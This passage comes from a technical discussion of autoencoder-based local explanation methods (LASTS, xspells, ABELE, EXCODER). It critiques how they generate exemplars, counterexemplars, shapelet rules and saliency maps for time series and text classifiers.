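LASTS starts with a wide sample around z and narrows it until no sample has a different label. The paper's pseudocode gives these steps:

1. Set θ to its starting value, which is 2 in the experiments, and draw 10,000 vectors around z.
2. Create an empty list of counterexemplars.
3. Decode the latest vectors and query b for their labels. If any label differs from that of η(z), halve θ, draw 10,000 new vectors around z and add those with a different label to the list.
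4. Repeat step 3 until a draw contains no different label, then return the vector on the list that is closest to z.

As printed, these steps can fail even when a counterexemplar exists, because the program never adds vectors from the first draw to the list. Suppose it samples evenly from a ball and the nearest counterexemplar is 1.5 away from z. The first draw, with radius 2, will probably contain some counterexemplars, but the program then halves the radius to 1. The second draw contains none, so the search ends with an empty list. If the first draw has no counterexemplars, the program skips the loop and also returns an empty list.

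In the paper's written description, unlike in its pseudocode, the program stores every counterexemplar it generates. Spinnato and colleagues report no failed searches, so the mistake may be only in the pseudocode. An implementation based on the pseudocode should store the changed-label vectors before halving θ and widen the search if the first draw contains none.

Even with that repair, the search is approximate. A draw of 10,000 vectors can miss a closer counterexemplar, particularly when there are many latent features. In a two-dimensional ball, a quarter of evenly spread samples lie within half the radius, but in 32 dimensions the share is about one in four billion, so nearly all samples lie close to the surface. Halving the radius helps because each new draw covers a smaller region, but the samples can still miss a small area with a different label.

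"Closest" also refers to distance in the latent space. Two vectors at the same distance from z can decode into series at very different distances from x, because the decoder's output may change a lot with one latent feature and hardly at all with another.

The search needs many queries. Even three draws require 30,000 labels from b, and although most searches ended after a few rounds, the longest took close to 20. A hospital that runs the classifier on its own computers can manage this many queries, but a patient who can only submit traces through a website probably can't.

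LASTS then draws 500 vectors around the counterexemplar rather than around z. With uniform-sphere sampling, the radius is the distance between the two, which puts z on the edge of the neighbourhood. Spinnato and colleagues chose this centre because the decision boundary passes close to the counterexemplar and they want neighbours on both sides of it. If one label is still rarer, the program oversamples it. The exemplars therefore show which instances near the boundary b assigns to x's class, and they may be less typical of that class than x is.

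### The label belongs to the reconstruction

Both methods use b to label decoded inputs. The neighbourhood is built around z, or around a vector found by searching from z, and z decodes into η(z), which only approximates x. The explanation therefore describes how b classifies inputs like η(z), and it applies to x only as far as b classifies x and η(z) alike. The comparison also cannot include anything the autoencoder has dropped from x.

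For time series, b usually gives a series and its reconstruction the same label. Spinnato and colleagues measured reconstruction accuracy, the share of series for which b(η(z)) = b(x), with the Rocket classifier as the black box. It ranged from 91% to 100% across the 15 datasets and rounded to 100% on six of them. These figures are high partly because the researchers kept adding latent features until accuracy reached 90%. Accuracy was lowest on Libras, a dataset of hand movements with 15 classes, where b gave about one in eleven reconstructed series a different label from the original.

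If reconstruction changes a series' label, it can reverse the explanation. Suppose b labels a heartbeat x normal but its reconstruction η(z) abnormal. The search in LASTS compares each sample with η(z), so it looks for a series that b does not label abnormal. The "counterexemplar" it returns may well be labeled normal, the same as x.

A simple safeguard is to query b with both x and η(z) before continuing. The GitHub user fspinna's usage example in *lasts*, the method's code repository, passes b's label for x to the function that chooses z and turns on an option named "check_label". The name suggests that the function looks for an encoding whose reconstruction keeps the label, whereas the paper describes the choice as depending only on distance.

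Even when x and its reconstruction η(z) receive the same label, they still differ. In the running example, the reconstruction is much smoother than the original series, which Spinnato and colleagues take as a sign that the autoencoder keeps the general shape and discards random noise. The counterexemplar also lacks this noise, so comparing it with η(z) instead of x shows only the change that reversed the label.

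### Reconstruction errors for texts

Texts lose much more in reconstruction. Lampridis and colleagues represented each text by its words, giving more weight to rarer ones, and measured the cosine distance between the original and its reconstruction. A distance of 0 means the same words in the same proportions, and 1 means no words in common.

They first trained their LSTM autoencoder on texts separate from the ones to be explained, which is the situation xspells would face with a new post. They measured an error of about 0.95 on both datasets they tried and dropped it. They kept two alternatives: the same kind of network trained on a set that included the texts to be explained, and Optimus.

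| Dataset | LSTM, trained on separate texts | LSTM, trained on the explained texts too | Optimus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech tweets | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Film reviews | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| YouTube comments | not reported | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Political statements | not reported | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Questions | not reported | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement from 0.95 to 0.26 on the tweets probably comes from memorisation. The second network trained on only slightly more tweets than the first (1,399 rather than 1,049), but its training set included every tweet that the researchers later explained. Lampridis and colleagues call this the best case and argue that it is realistic for developers who debug a classifier on a fixed, representative set of texts. The result is little guide to how well xspells would explain new posts.

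Optimus was not trained on the explained texts, but its error on tweets and film reviews was as high as that of the network it replaced. Lampridis and colleagues respond that Optimus generates texts with a similar meaning but different words, which a measure based on shared words counts as errors. This objection is fair, since "awful film" and "terrible movie" would get the worst possible score. But they do not measure meaning separately, and the exemplar about American cities suggests that the meaning often changes too.

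They also don't report how many texts keep their label after reconstruction, and their examples suggest that some don't. One example is the YouTube comment "Check out this video on youtube", which is spam. They say the random forest misclassified it in the run with Optimus. The exemplars include "best song for dancing", and the counterexemplars include "hey everyone check out my new song at youtube", so the two groups seem to be swapped. But when they used Anchor to explain the label that the same kind of forest gave this comment, Anchor returned a rule for spam.

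A classifier's label for a comment can't depend on which autoencoder somebody uses to explain it. Unless the researchers trained a different forest for the Optimus run, the forest most likely labelled the original comment spam and its reconstruction not spam. If so, the explanation is for the reconstruction's label, and a user who wants to know why the original comment was flagged gets harmless comments as the most similar examples.

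### When the latent vector carries too little information

Text autoencoders are prone to a failure called KL vanishing, in which the penalty term falls almost to zero during training. An LSTM decoder produces a sentence step by step and can often predict the next step from the previous ones. After "check out this", for instance, "video" is a likely next word whatever z contains. If the decoder relies on such predictions, the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by giving every text the same distribution, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. The vector z then carries no information about x, and texts decoded from nearby vectors are no more similar to x than any others.

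Lampridis and colleagues saw signs of this in the network they dropped, where the penalty was much smaller than the reconstruction error. They tried annealing, a common remedy that starts training with little or no weight on the penalty and gradually increases that weight, so that the decoder learns to use z first. The results were still not good enough. Overfitting may also have contributed, since the error on held-out texts began to rise after about 30 epochs.

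The network also limits the length of the texts. It receives each text as a grid with one row per word position and one column per vocabulary word. For the political statements, the grid had 67 rows and 5,319 columns, or 356,373 numbers per text. A 1,000-word article with the same vocabulary would need more than five million numbers. Lampridis and colleagues suggest replacing the columns with word embeddings, short vectors that represent the meanings of words. This would shrink the input, but the decoder would still have to rebuild a long text from a single latent vector.

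### Discrete codes and other newer latent spaces

Recent work changes what the latent space contains. ILLUME needs no decoder, but it isn't suited to raw time series.

*EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld et al., 2026) instead represents a time series as a sequence of discrete codes, each tied to a stretch of 25 observations. One of its two autoencoders, the VQ-VAE, learns a fixed list of vectors called a codebook and replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry. The other learns a probability for each code and samples codes using those probabilities. An ECG trace of 140 observations would become about six codes, and a reader can look at the part of the trace each code represents.

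Their classifier takes these codes as its input, so the explanation and the classifier use the same representation. This removes the gap between x and η(z) described above, but it requires training a new classifier on the codes. A hospital that wants to understand a classifier it already uses on raw ECG traces can't apply the method to it directly.

EXCODER also differs from LIME in how it alters inputs. To test how much a code matters, it replaces the code with a special "unknown" code. The researchers replace 10% or 15% of the codes in the same way during training, so the classifier has already learned to handle the gaps that the explanation method introduces. LIME deletes words without preparing the classifier in this way.

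The method scores codes by their importance and doesn't generate exemplars or counterexemplars. Its latent space could still be used to generate them, because replacing one code should mainly alter one stretch of the series, whereas a small step in LASTS's latent space can alter the whole series. A counterexemplar made this way would be easier to compare with the original, if the new code fits the stretches on either side of it.

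## Choosing exemplars and counterexemplars for a text

After the black box b has labelled the neighbourhood, xspells has about 200 artificial texts. It shows the reader five exemplars and five counterexemplars, and the choice of these ten considerably affects what the reader concludes about b. The selection step comes from ABELE, the image method that first fitted a LORE-style tree to latent vectors instead of table rows.

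### ABELE draws new images from the tree's rules

ABELE, by Guidotti and colleagues, uses an adversarial autoencoder to encode a picture x as a vector z with only 4 features for handwritten digits, 8 for clothing and 16 for small colour photographs. LORE's genetic search then produces latent vectors around z. ABELE filters them with the autoencoder's discriminator, an extra network kept from training, which scores each vector between 0 and 1. ABELE discards vectors that score below 0.5. Users can raise this threshold to admit only more reliable pictures or lower it to speed up the search.

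This filter may be weaker than it looks, because adversarial training pushes the encoder to produce vectors that the discriminator can't distinguish from random draws. If the training succeeds completely, ordinary vectors all score close to 0.5, so a threshold at that value separates them more or less arbitrarily.

ABELE decodes the vectors that pass, queries b for their labels and fits the tree. As in LORE, the path of z gives the factual rule, and the paths to other labels that z almost satisfies give the counterfactual rules. ABELE then draws new random vectors and keeps those that satisfy the factual rule as exemplars and those that satisfy a counterfactual rule as counterexemplars. It passes them through the discriminator and the decoder to produce the new images that the user sees.

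Guidotti and colleagues describe no query to b in this second round. The tree alone determines whether a new picture counts as a counterexemplar, so where the tree is wrong, the user may see a picture that b labels the same as x. LORE's counterfactual instances often failed for the same reason, and here too, querying b once per picture would catch the failures.

Well-chosen examples can be easy to read. For a handwritten nine, one exemplar looks very much like a four, but the top of its loop is closed. One counterexemplar, which b labels a four, has a gap at the top of the loop, and another, which b labels a seven, has a lower part that is too thin. ABELE can also decode points along the straight line in latent space from z to a counterexemplar's vector, so a user can watch a nine turn into a four.

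The exemplars also yield a saliency map. For each pixel i, ABELE takes the median difference between x and its exemplars:

s[i] = median over all exemplars e of (x[i] − e[i])

Where the median is near zero, as on the leg of the nine, the pixel may have to stay as it is for b to keep the label, or it may match across all the exemplars only because none of the sampled vectors happened to change it. Guidotti and colleagues' conclusion that the pixel cannot change is therefore too strong.

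### From a labelled neighbourhood to ten texts

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes xspells as a re-implementation of ABELE for texts. Both use a latent tree, but xspells has no discriminator filter. After fitting the tree, it selects from the neighbours it already has instead of drawing new vectors.

Each neighbour consists of a latent vector, the text it decodes into and b's label for that text. In the pseudocode that Lampridis and colleagues gave for the first version, the program balances the classes before it queries b. If the code follows that order, b also labels the vectors that SMOTE adds. The selection then runs as follows:

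1. Fit a decision tree to the vectors and their labels.
2. Follow z through the tree to its leaf, the end point of its path. The tests along the path are the conditions of the factual rule.
3. Compare the leaf's label with b's label. If they differ, generate a new neighbourhood and start again.
4. Collect the neighbours in the same leaf as z that b gives the label y, and take the five nearest to z as exemplars.
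5. Collect the neighbours that break at least one of the conditions and that b gives a different label, and choose five of them as counterexemplars.
6. List the five most common words in each group with their relative frequencies.

Steps 4 and 5 sort the neighbours into four groups and leave two of them unused:

| | b gives the label y | b gives a different label |
|---|---|---|
| In the same leaf as z | possible exemplar | unused |
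| In another leaf | unused | possible counterexemplar |

Lampridis and colleagues report that the restart in step 3 was never necessary. Their measurements cover roughly 2,000 explanations, from about 100 texts for each combination of five datasets, two classifiers and two autoencoders. A tree fitted to 200 vectors with at least 500 features each would normally mislabel at least a few of 2,000 unseen vectors. The trees' training data may have included z itself, in which case the check in step 3 would be very unlikely to fail.

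### What the tree adds

The classifier labels the examples, and the tree plays no part in this. For one political statement in Lampridis and colleagues' extended study, the decoder produced the sentence "with those first principles it allowed a fellow like me to get in" in the runs for both classifiers. It was a counterexemplar for the random forest and an exemplar for the neural network because the two classifiers labelled it differently.

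The tree filters out almost no counterexemplars. Lampridis and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings, under which a tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single label. A leaf that contains only the label y has no differently labelled neighbours to exclude, so every neighbour with a different label is a possible counterexemplar, just as it would be without a tree. The trees in the study agreed with b on 97% to 99% of the neighbours, which leaves at most about six disagreements among 200 neighbours, spread over all the leaves.

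Limiting the tree's depth to simplify it would make the filter start to matter, but probably for the worse. Suppose the neighbour nearest to z has a different label from x but falls in the same leaf as z. It is the best counterexemplar available, but xspells would leave it out because the tree failed to separate it from z.

The tree affects which neighbours can be exemplars. Suppose its only test is whether latent feature 40 is at most 0.30, and z has a value of 0.28. A neighbour with the same label as x but a value of 0.31 falls in another leaf, so it can't be an exemplar even if it is the nearest of all 200. A more distant neighbour with that label and a value of 0.10 can still be an exemplar.

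A reasonable argument for this is that b may give two texts the same label for different reasons, while a leaf collects texts that are alike in the latent features that separate the labels nearby. The exemplars would then be texts that b labels y for roughly the same reason as x. But this holds only if the tree has found features that affect b's labels. With 500 features and 200 neighbours, some features will separate the labels well by chance, and a tree algorithm can't distinguish these from the ones that do affect b's labels. Lampridis and colleagues did not compare xspells with the obvious alternative of showing the nearest neighbours with each label, without a tree, so there is little reason to think the tree improves the examples.

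xspells doesn't show the reader the factual rule either, because conditions on latent features have no meaning in words. Lampridis and colleagues list this as a limitation in both versions, and call decoding such rules into rules about texts "a challenging task". LORE presents its readable tree as the explanation, whereas xspells uses the tree only as a hidden intermediate step.

Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) take the objection further in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*. They argue that methods of this kind explain one black box with another, possibly more complicated one, because the user cannot foresee how a change in the latent space will alter the text. A decision tree does not answer this objection, because it tests the features of an opaque autoencoder. The objection is weaker against the examples than against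 the tree, since anyone can read a generated sentence and check b's label for it without understanding how the autoencoder produced it.

ABELE relies on its tree much more heavily than xspells does. Its counterfactual rules pick out regions of the latent space, and each rule leads to a specific label, so a program could use only the rules for the label a user asks about, such as "four" if the user wonders why a digit is not a four. In xspells, counterexemplars may come from any leaf and, if the classifier has more than two labels, may have any of the other labels. The advantage of xspells is that errors in its tree can only lead to a poorer choice of examples, not to an example with the wrong label.

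### Choosing counterexemplars that differ from each other

The first version of xspells took the five nearest candidates each for exemplars and counterexemplars, and the texts in a group could be nearly identical. For one hateful tweet, two of the three exemplars that Lampridis and colleagues published differed only by two extra words at the end of one. ABELE has the same problem with texts. According to *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023), most of ABELE's examples for a given review were identical.

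The extended version therefore scores a whole set S of counterexemplars at once:

h(S) = (number of distinct neighbours covered by S) − λ · (sum of the distances from z to the members of S)

Each candidate covers its k nearest neighbours, including itself (k = 5 in the experiments), and a neighbour that several candidates cover counts only once. Two candidates in the same small cluster therefore add little more than one alone. The program rescales every latent feature to the range from 0 to 1 before measuring distances. Lampridis and colleagues note that the same score could choose exemplars, but they report using it for counterexemplars in their experiments.

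The parameter λ sets the price of distance. A set containing only the nearest candidate, at distance d₀, scores k − λd₀, which is positive if λ is below k/d₀. To stay safely under that limit for any k, the researchers set

λ = 1/(2d₀)

Finding the best set by trying every combination would take too long, as there are about 75 million ways to choose five candidates out of 100. xspells uses a greedy algorithm that adds one candidate at a time and doubles the cost of distance while it does so:

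1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each remaining candidate a, compute its gain, which is the number of neighbours it would newly cover minus 2λ · dist(a, z).
3. If the highest gain is zero or less, stop. Otherwise add that candidate to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has the requested size.

Suppose there are three candidates, k is 3 and λ is 2, so the penalty per unit of distance is 4. Candidates a₁ and a₂ cover the same three neighbours, and a₃ covers three others.

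| Candidate | Distance to z | Gain at the start | Gain after a₁ is in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.20 | 3 − 0.80 = 2.20 | – |
| a₂ | 0.22 | 3 − 0.88 = 2.12 | 0 − 0.88 = −0.88 |
| a₃ | 0.50 | 3 − 2.00 = 1.00 | 3 − 2.00 = 1.00 |

Choosing two candidates by distance alone would give a₁ and a₂, but the greedy algorithm chooses a₁ and then a₃. Even if the user had asked for three, the algorithm would return only these two, because adding a₂ would lower the score.

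The researchers' own formula would set λ to 1/(2 × 0.20), or 2.5, and the algorithm would make the same choices with gains of 2 and 0.5. The formula also makes the algorithm easier to understand, because 2λ is 1/d₀ and the cost of a candidate is therefore its distance divided by the distance of the nearest one. The cost is 1 for the nearest candidate and 3 for one three times as far away. With k = 5, a candidate almost five times as far away as the nearest can still enter the set if it covers five new neighbours.

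As a result, the algorithm returns an empty set when k is 1. The nearest candidate then covers one neighbour, itself, at a cost of 1, so its gain is zero and the program stops. The researchers' formula ensures a positive score for k = 1 only until the algorithm doubles the cost. The problem does not occur when k is 2 or more.

Having few candidates can also make the set smaller. Suppose b gives only six neighbours a different label from x, k is 5, and the program counts coverage among those six. The first choice covers five of them, so any other candidate can add at most one, and that gain never exceeds its cost. The user gets a single counterexemplar, even though five others were available. This may be better than adding near-copies, but it gives the user very little to compare.

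For texts, the program in effect maximises coverage and uses distance only to break ties. With 500 latent features, all 200 neighbours are almost equally far from z, so the distance term is between 1 and roughly 1.1 for every candidate. Coverage is a whole number of neighbours, so covering one more always outweighs any difference in the distance term.

The algorithm comes from Nikolakaki, Ene and Terzi (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Balancing Submodularity and Cost*. One of their applications is hiring a team of experts who between them have the skills a project needs, without paying too much. An expert adds less to a team that already has most of the same skills, just as a candidate adds less to a set that already covers most of its neighbours. This property, called submodularity, is the basis of their guarantee. If f is the coverage of a set and c is its cost in the original score,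 λ times the total distance, then the greedy set S and the best possible set S* satisfy

f(S) − c(S) ≥ ½ f(S*) − c(S*)

The factor ½ applies only to the coverage, so this does not guarantee half of the best score. Nikolakaki and colleagues explain that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best score, because the score may be negative and deciding whether any set scores above zero is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

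The guarantee is weak in practice. In the example with λ = 2, the best pair is a₁ and a₃, with a coverage of 6 and a cost of 1.4, so the guarantee requires a score of at least 3 − 1.4 = 1.6. The greedy set scores 4.6, but the redundant pair that the algorithm is supposed to avoid, a₁ and a₂, would also satisfy the guarantee with a score of 2.16. Lampridis and colleagues mention another algorithm that raises the factor from ½ to about 0.63. Nikolakaki and colleagues accept the lower factor because their version runs much faster on large collections, but speed matters little with 200 neighbours.

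In a simulation with 100 random candidates, the greedy algorithm spread its ten choices fairly evenly over the candidates. Lampridis and colleagues tried a more obvious score, the average distance between the chosen candidates minus a multiple of their average distance from z. Choosing by this score gave candidates near the decision boundary, some of them close together. The researchers prefer the even spread, but that preference is debatable because candidates near the boundary show the smallest changes that reverse the label. Lowering k moves the greedy choices closer to z.

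On all five datasets, the greedy algorithm chose sets that scored higher on h than the nearest candidates did. This is expected because the algorithm tries to maximise h. But h describes latent vectors, and the researchers did not measure whether the decoded sentences differed more from each other.

Cai and colleagues use a different definition of diversity, which applies to the texts themselves. Their method also builds up the set one example at a time, and scores each candidate v by

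λ(1 − d(v, x)) + (1 − λ) · (average distance between v − x and s − x, over the examples s already chosen)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and each text is a vector of word weights. The difference v − x shows which words to add and remove to turn x into v. Two examples that change the same words in the same way count as similar, so the method favours examples that alter x in different ways. This seems more useful than coverage for a reader who wants to know what affects b's output, because each example tests a different change.

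### Examples for one YouTube comment

Lampridis and colleagues explained the classification of the spam comment "Check out this video on youtube" in four runs, with two classifiers and two autoencoders. For each run they printed three exemplars and two counterexemplars. The table shows two of each, with the original spelling.

| Autoencoder | Classifier | Exemplars | Counterexemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
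| LSTM | random forest | "please suscribe i am bored of 5 subscribers"; "please subscribe me for the wet seal" | "subscribe i ll u are watching in"; "oh my god go to 1 billion of replay" |
| LSTM | neural network | "subscribe and if you are watching"; "please subscribe me for u longer" | "i m rather hear some propa explicit"; "what i m shufflin as if gangnam style" |
| Optimus | random forest | "best song for dancing"; "imfao is epic music video" | "like this comment on youtube"; "hey everyone check out my new song at youtube" |
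| Optimus | neural network | "check out my black dubstep video"; "yeah check out this playlist on youtube" | "the rules section shuffle 5 song videos"; "eminem beat eminem in the cross fire" |

The run with Optimus and the neural network worked best. Both exemplars in the table invite people to "check out" something, and neither counterexemplar does. "Check" is also the most common word across all the exemplars. LIME's scores are consistent with this, with "check" and "out" scoring highest for this classifier at 0.22 each.

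With the LSTM autoencoder, the exemplars are recognisable as spam but have little to do with the comment. They contain requests for subscribers, which it doesn't, and they don't show whether b would still have flagged the comment without "check out". In the run with the forest, "subscribe" is among the most common words listed for both groups, so the lists don't separate spam from harmless comments.

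Lampridis and colleagues attribute the reversed groups in the run with Optimus and the forest to a misclassification. Examples can reveal such an error. A moderator who saw an obvious advertisement next to exemplars like "best song for dancing" would realise at once that something had gone wrong.

But b labels the reconstruction η(z), not the comment itself, so the error may have arisen in the reconstruction. The results on the other datasets make this more likely. Lampridis and colleagues list five misclassifications among their printed examples: this one, two for a film review and two for the question "What is money made of?" For each, they list no error for the same type of classifier on the same text in the run with the other autoencoder. If the exemplars seem to belong to the wrong class, a user can query b with x itself to find out whether the classifier or the autoencoder failed.

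The question about money also produced one of the clearer explanations. The classifier separates questions about entities, such as substances or products, from all others. With the LSTM autoencoder and the neural network, the exemplars included "what are the components of polyester", which is close to the original in form and meaning. In the run with the forest, one counterexemplar was "what does the dot on the letter i mean". Lampridis and colleagues observe that the exemplars are questions about entities, while the counterexemplars are requests for definitions or explanations. Explanations for new questions would probably be worse, since this autoencoder had already trained on the question about money.

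The explanations of film reviews were poor in both versions. In the first, one exemplar for a negative review that called a film forgettable was "It has ever under trash without to a familiar". Lampridis and colleagues point out that the exemplars for this review contain negative words, such as "trash" and "unfunny", that the original doesn't use. This is an advantage over LIME, but a reader learns only that b associates "trash" with bad reviews, which is obvious. The researchers' objection to LIME's unnatural fragments also applies to the exemplar quoted above.

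Papers on competing methods reach a similar conclusion. *XPROAX* (2021) gives "lousy range only" as an example of xspells output that is too generic and incomplete to have much connection with the input. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* describes a review in which three other methods identified "bland" as the decisive word, while xspells returned only generic words and sentences. Researchers presenting a competing method have a reason to pick examples that favour it, but the xspells outputs that Lampridis and colleagues chose to print have the same faults.

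Even fluent counterexemplars can be hard to use if they differ from x in too many ways. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) notes that searching a latent space, as xspells does, doesn't guarantee that only a few features of the input change. "Eminem beat eminem in the cross fire" differs from the YouTube comment in topic, grammar and nearly every word, and any of these differences could be why b labels it differently. Similarly, in the hate speech runs, one counterexemplar to an abusive tweet is a question about whether a guinea pig was okay. A reader learns from it that b does not label every tweet as hate, but not which word in the original tweet led to the label.

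Anchor's examples are much closer to the original. For the forest and the same YouTube comment, it returned the rule that a text containing "out" and "youtube" is spam, with a precision of 100% on its altered texts. Its examples included "check out this page on youtube" and "cut out the video on youtube". Each changes only one or two words, so a reader can see that b still labels the comment spam without "check" or "video". However, they all follow the pattern of the original sentence, and some, like "file out play list on youtube", make no sense. They are also all examples of spam, so a reader still needs a counterexemplar to learn what would make the comment acceptable.

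## From similar time series to rules about their shapes

xspells stops once it has chosen its examples, because its rules concern latent features that nobody can read. LASTS also gives the reader a rule, such as "if the series contains this rising stretch, b labels it a bell". To produce one, it lists the short shapes that each generated series contains and fits a decision tree to these lists. The rule then refers to something a reader can find on a plot.

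### Two trees in 2020, one in 2023

The method began as a master's thesis. Spinnato (2020), in *A Model Agnostic Local Explainer for Time Series Black-Box Classifiers*, generated neighbours with an autoencoder, extracted rules with a local decision tree, and presented the result as example series plus a rule about shapelets. The version that Guidotti and colleagues published later that year uses two trees in sequence:

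1. Generate latent vectors around z and fit a first decision tree to them in the latent space.
2. Keep the vectors that satisfy this tree's rules and decode them. They become the exemplars and counterexemplars.
3. Fit a second tree to the decoded series, with shapelets as features, and show its rules to the reader.

Like the tree in ABELE, the first tree provides latent rules for selecting examples. *Exploiting auto-encoders for explaining black-box classifiers* (Guidotti, 2022) turned the first two steps into a general framework for any type of data. The decoded examples can then support whatever kind of explanation suits the data.

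In the 2023 version of LASTS, Spinnato and colleagues dropped the latent tree. This version fits a single tree to the subsequences (unbroken stretches of observations) of all 500 series generated around the nearest counterexemplar.

The latent tree lets a program take several counterexemplars from the same region of the latent space. But the shapelet tree learns only from series that the latent tree selected. If the latent tree puts the border between two labels in the wrong place, the shapelet tree may never receive the series that would have revealed the mistake, and a reader can't tell this from the final rule.

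The 2023 design removes that source of error because b's label alone decides whether a neighbour is an exemplar or a counterexemplar. But it doesn't try to group series that b may label alike for the same reason. Nobody has measured how much the latent tree contributed. The 2023 experiments compare the old version with several new ones, but the new ones also sample their neighbours differently.

### Measuring whether a series contains a shapelet

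A tree needs a table with one row per series and one column per feature. The shapelet transform produces such a table from distances. It slides a shapelet s of length l along a series x, one observation at a time, and compares s with the stretch of x at each position. The smallest distance goes into the table:

dist(x, s) = min over j of √( Σᵢ (x[j + i] − s[i])² )

Here j is the number of observations before the stretch, and i runs from 1 to l. This formula uses Euclidean distance, but other distances work too.

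Take the shapelet (2, 4, 3) and the series (1, 2, 5, 3, 1). The shapelet fits in three positions:

| Stretch of the series | Squared differences | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | 1 + 4 + 4 | 3.00 |
| 2, 5, 3 | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1.00 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 9 + 1 + 4 | 3.74 |

The table entry is 1.00. For the flatter series (1, 2, 2, 2, 1), the smallest distance is 2.24, so the shapelet matches it less well.

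LASTS then counts a series as containing a shapelet if the distance between them is below a threshold τ. With τ = 1.5, the first series contains (2, 4, 3) and the second does not. To choose τ, LASTS tries every decile of all the distances in the table and keeps the one that gives the most accurate tree.

The same threshold τ applies to every shapelet. If a shapelet is so jagged that even its best matches are far from it, the program may record it as absent from every series, even though its distances to those series would have separated the labels.

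An algorithm called LTS learns the shapelets by adjusting their values with gradient descent until the distances separate the labels well. A shapelet learned this way does not have to occur in any of the series. It is a typical outline, and the reader sees it drawn over the place where it fits best.

### Turning a series into letters

LASTS can also use SAX (Symbolic Aggregate approXimation), which is now its default. SAX divides a series into equal intervals, averages the observations in each, and replaces every average with a letter.

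Suppose a series has eight observations and SAX divides it into four intervals. With four letters, the usual cut-off points are −0.67, 0 and 0.67, which split a standard normal distribution into four equal parts.

| Observations | Average | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −1.3 | −1.4 | a |
| −0.5, −0.3 | −0.4 | b |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | c |
| 1.4, 1.6 | 1.5 | d |

The series becomes the word "abcd", which contains the shorter word "bcd", the code for a steady rise. A series that jumps to a plateau and drops back might become "adda", which doesn't contain "bcd". No threshold τ is necessary, because a series either contains a word or doesn't. The SAX-SEQL algorithm searches for the words that best separate the labels, and the program can translate each word back into the stretch of the series it came from.

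Averaging removes noise, but it also flattens any spike much shorter than an interval. A small change in an average near a cut-off point can also change its letter. If the third average above fell from 0.3 to −0.01, the word would become "abbd", and the series would no longer contain "bcd" even though its shape would look almost the same.

### From presence and absence to a rule

Trees that test whether a time series contains a shapelet are older than LASTS. *Explainable time series tweaking* (2018) describes the random shapelet forest, a classifier made of many such trees. The forest classifies accurately but is a black box. LASTS needs only one tree, which can be small enough to read.

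Spinnato and colleagues illustrate the method with a synthetic dataset of noisy series in three classes. A cylinder jumps to a plateau and drops back, a bell rises gradually and then drops, and a funnel jumps up and then declines gradually. The black box labels the series x a bell. The tree needs only one test, whether a series contains a rising subsequence with the identifier s327, and gives two rules:

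- factual rule: if the series contains s327, then bell;
- counterfactual rule: if the series does not contain s327, then not bell.

The second rule ends in "not bell" because LASTS merges all other labels into one before it fits the tree. Here, b labelled every counterexemplar a cylinder, so LASTS fitted the tree only to bells and cylinders. Funnels also lack a gradual rise, so the rule may well hold for them, but this neighbourhood provides no evidence that it does.

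In a larger tree, a path may require some subsequences to be present and others to be absent. As in LORE, the counterfactual rule comes from a path that changes as few of these conditions as possible. This rule is less specific than one about income. A borrower who reads "income above 900" knows what to change, but a series can lack s327 in many ways, most of which look nothing like a cylinder. The counterexemplars show the ways that occurred in the neighbourhood.

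The rules also omit where a subsequence occurs and how often. Spinnato and colleagues note as a limitation that the rules don't count repeated occurrences. This would matter for a classifier that detects an irregular heart rhythm by counting beats.

LASTS follows the reconstruction η(z) through the tree but prints the rule as a statement about x. A noisy original may lack the exact word that its smoother reconstruction contains, so a program should also check the rule's conditions against x before showing them.

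### The saliency map comes from one counterexemplar

LASTS calculates its saliency map without the tree. It subtracts the decoded nearest counterexemplar from the reconstruction at each time point t and ignores the sign:

saliency[t] = | η(z)[t] − η(z′)[t] |

Here z′ is the latent vector of the nearest counterexemplar. If four points have the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 in the reconstruction and 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3 in the counterexemplar, their scores are 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, so the third and fourth points differ most.

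The map doesn't require dividing the time series into segments, but it also doesn't show the direction of each change. A reader has to look at the counterexemplar to learn that the last two points went down.

The scores also measure how much the series changed at each point, which may differ from how much that change affected b's output. If b is very sensitive to the second point and insensitive to the third, the change of 0.1 may have reversed the label while the change of 0.8 had no effect. Because the map depends on a single counterexemplar, another one at almost the same distance could produce a different map.

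### A heartbeat and a hand movement

The ECG5000 dataset contains 5,000 heartbeats in one normal and four abnormal classes. For Spinnato and colleagues' normal heartbeat, which Rocket labelled correctly, the examples and the saliency map both point to the V-shape at the right-hand end. The rules concern something else:

- factual rule: if the series contains s221 and s264, then normal;
- counterfactual rule: if the series contains s221 but not s264, then premature ventricular contraction.

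A premature ventricular contraction is an early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The tree could only separate normal from not normal, but all the abnormal neighbours were premature ventricular contractions, so the rule can be specific to that class. Both rules require s221, so neither covers a heartbeat without it. They differ only on s264, and according to the researchers, the abnormal traces are flatter where s264 would be.

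Spinnato and colleagues describe the map and the rules as complementary. They expect the two to cover different areas, because the map highlights the largest changes while a rule can pick up a small change anywhere in the series.

Another reason for the mismatch is that the autoencoder compresses each of these heartbeats to two latent features, so many parts of the trace change together. Neighbours with the V-shape probably also tend to lack s264. The tree could separate the labels by either difference, and it uses whichever one its algorithm selects. Rocket might respond only to the V-shape while the rule mentions only s264.

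The map, the examples and the rules all come from the same autoencoder. Spinnato and colleagues regard this shared source as the main advantage of LASTS, but it also limits how much the three parts of the explanation can confirm each other. If the autoencoder distorts the end of a trace, the distortion can enter all three.

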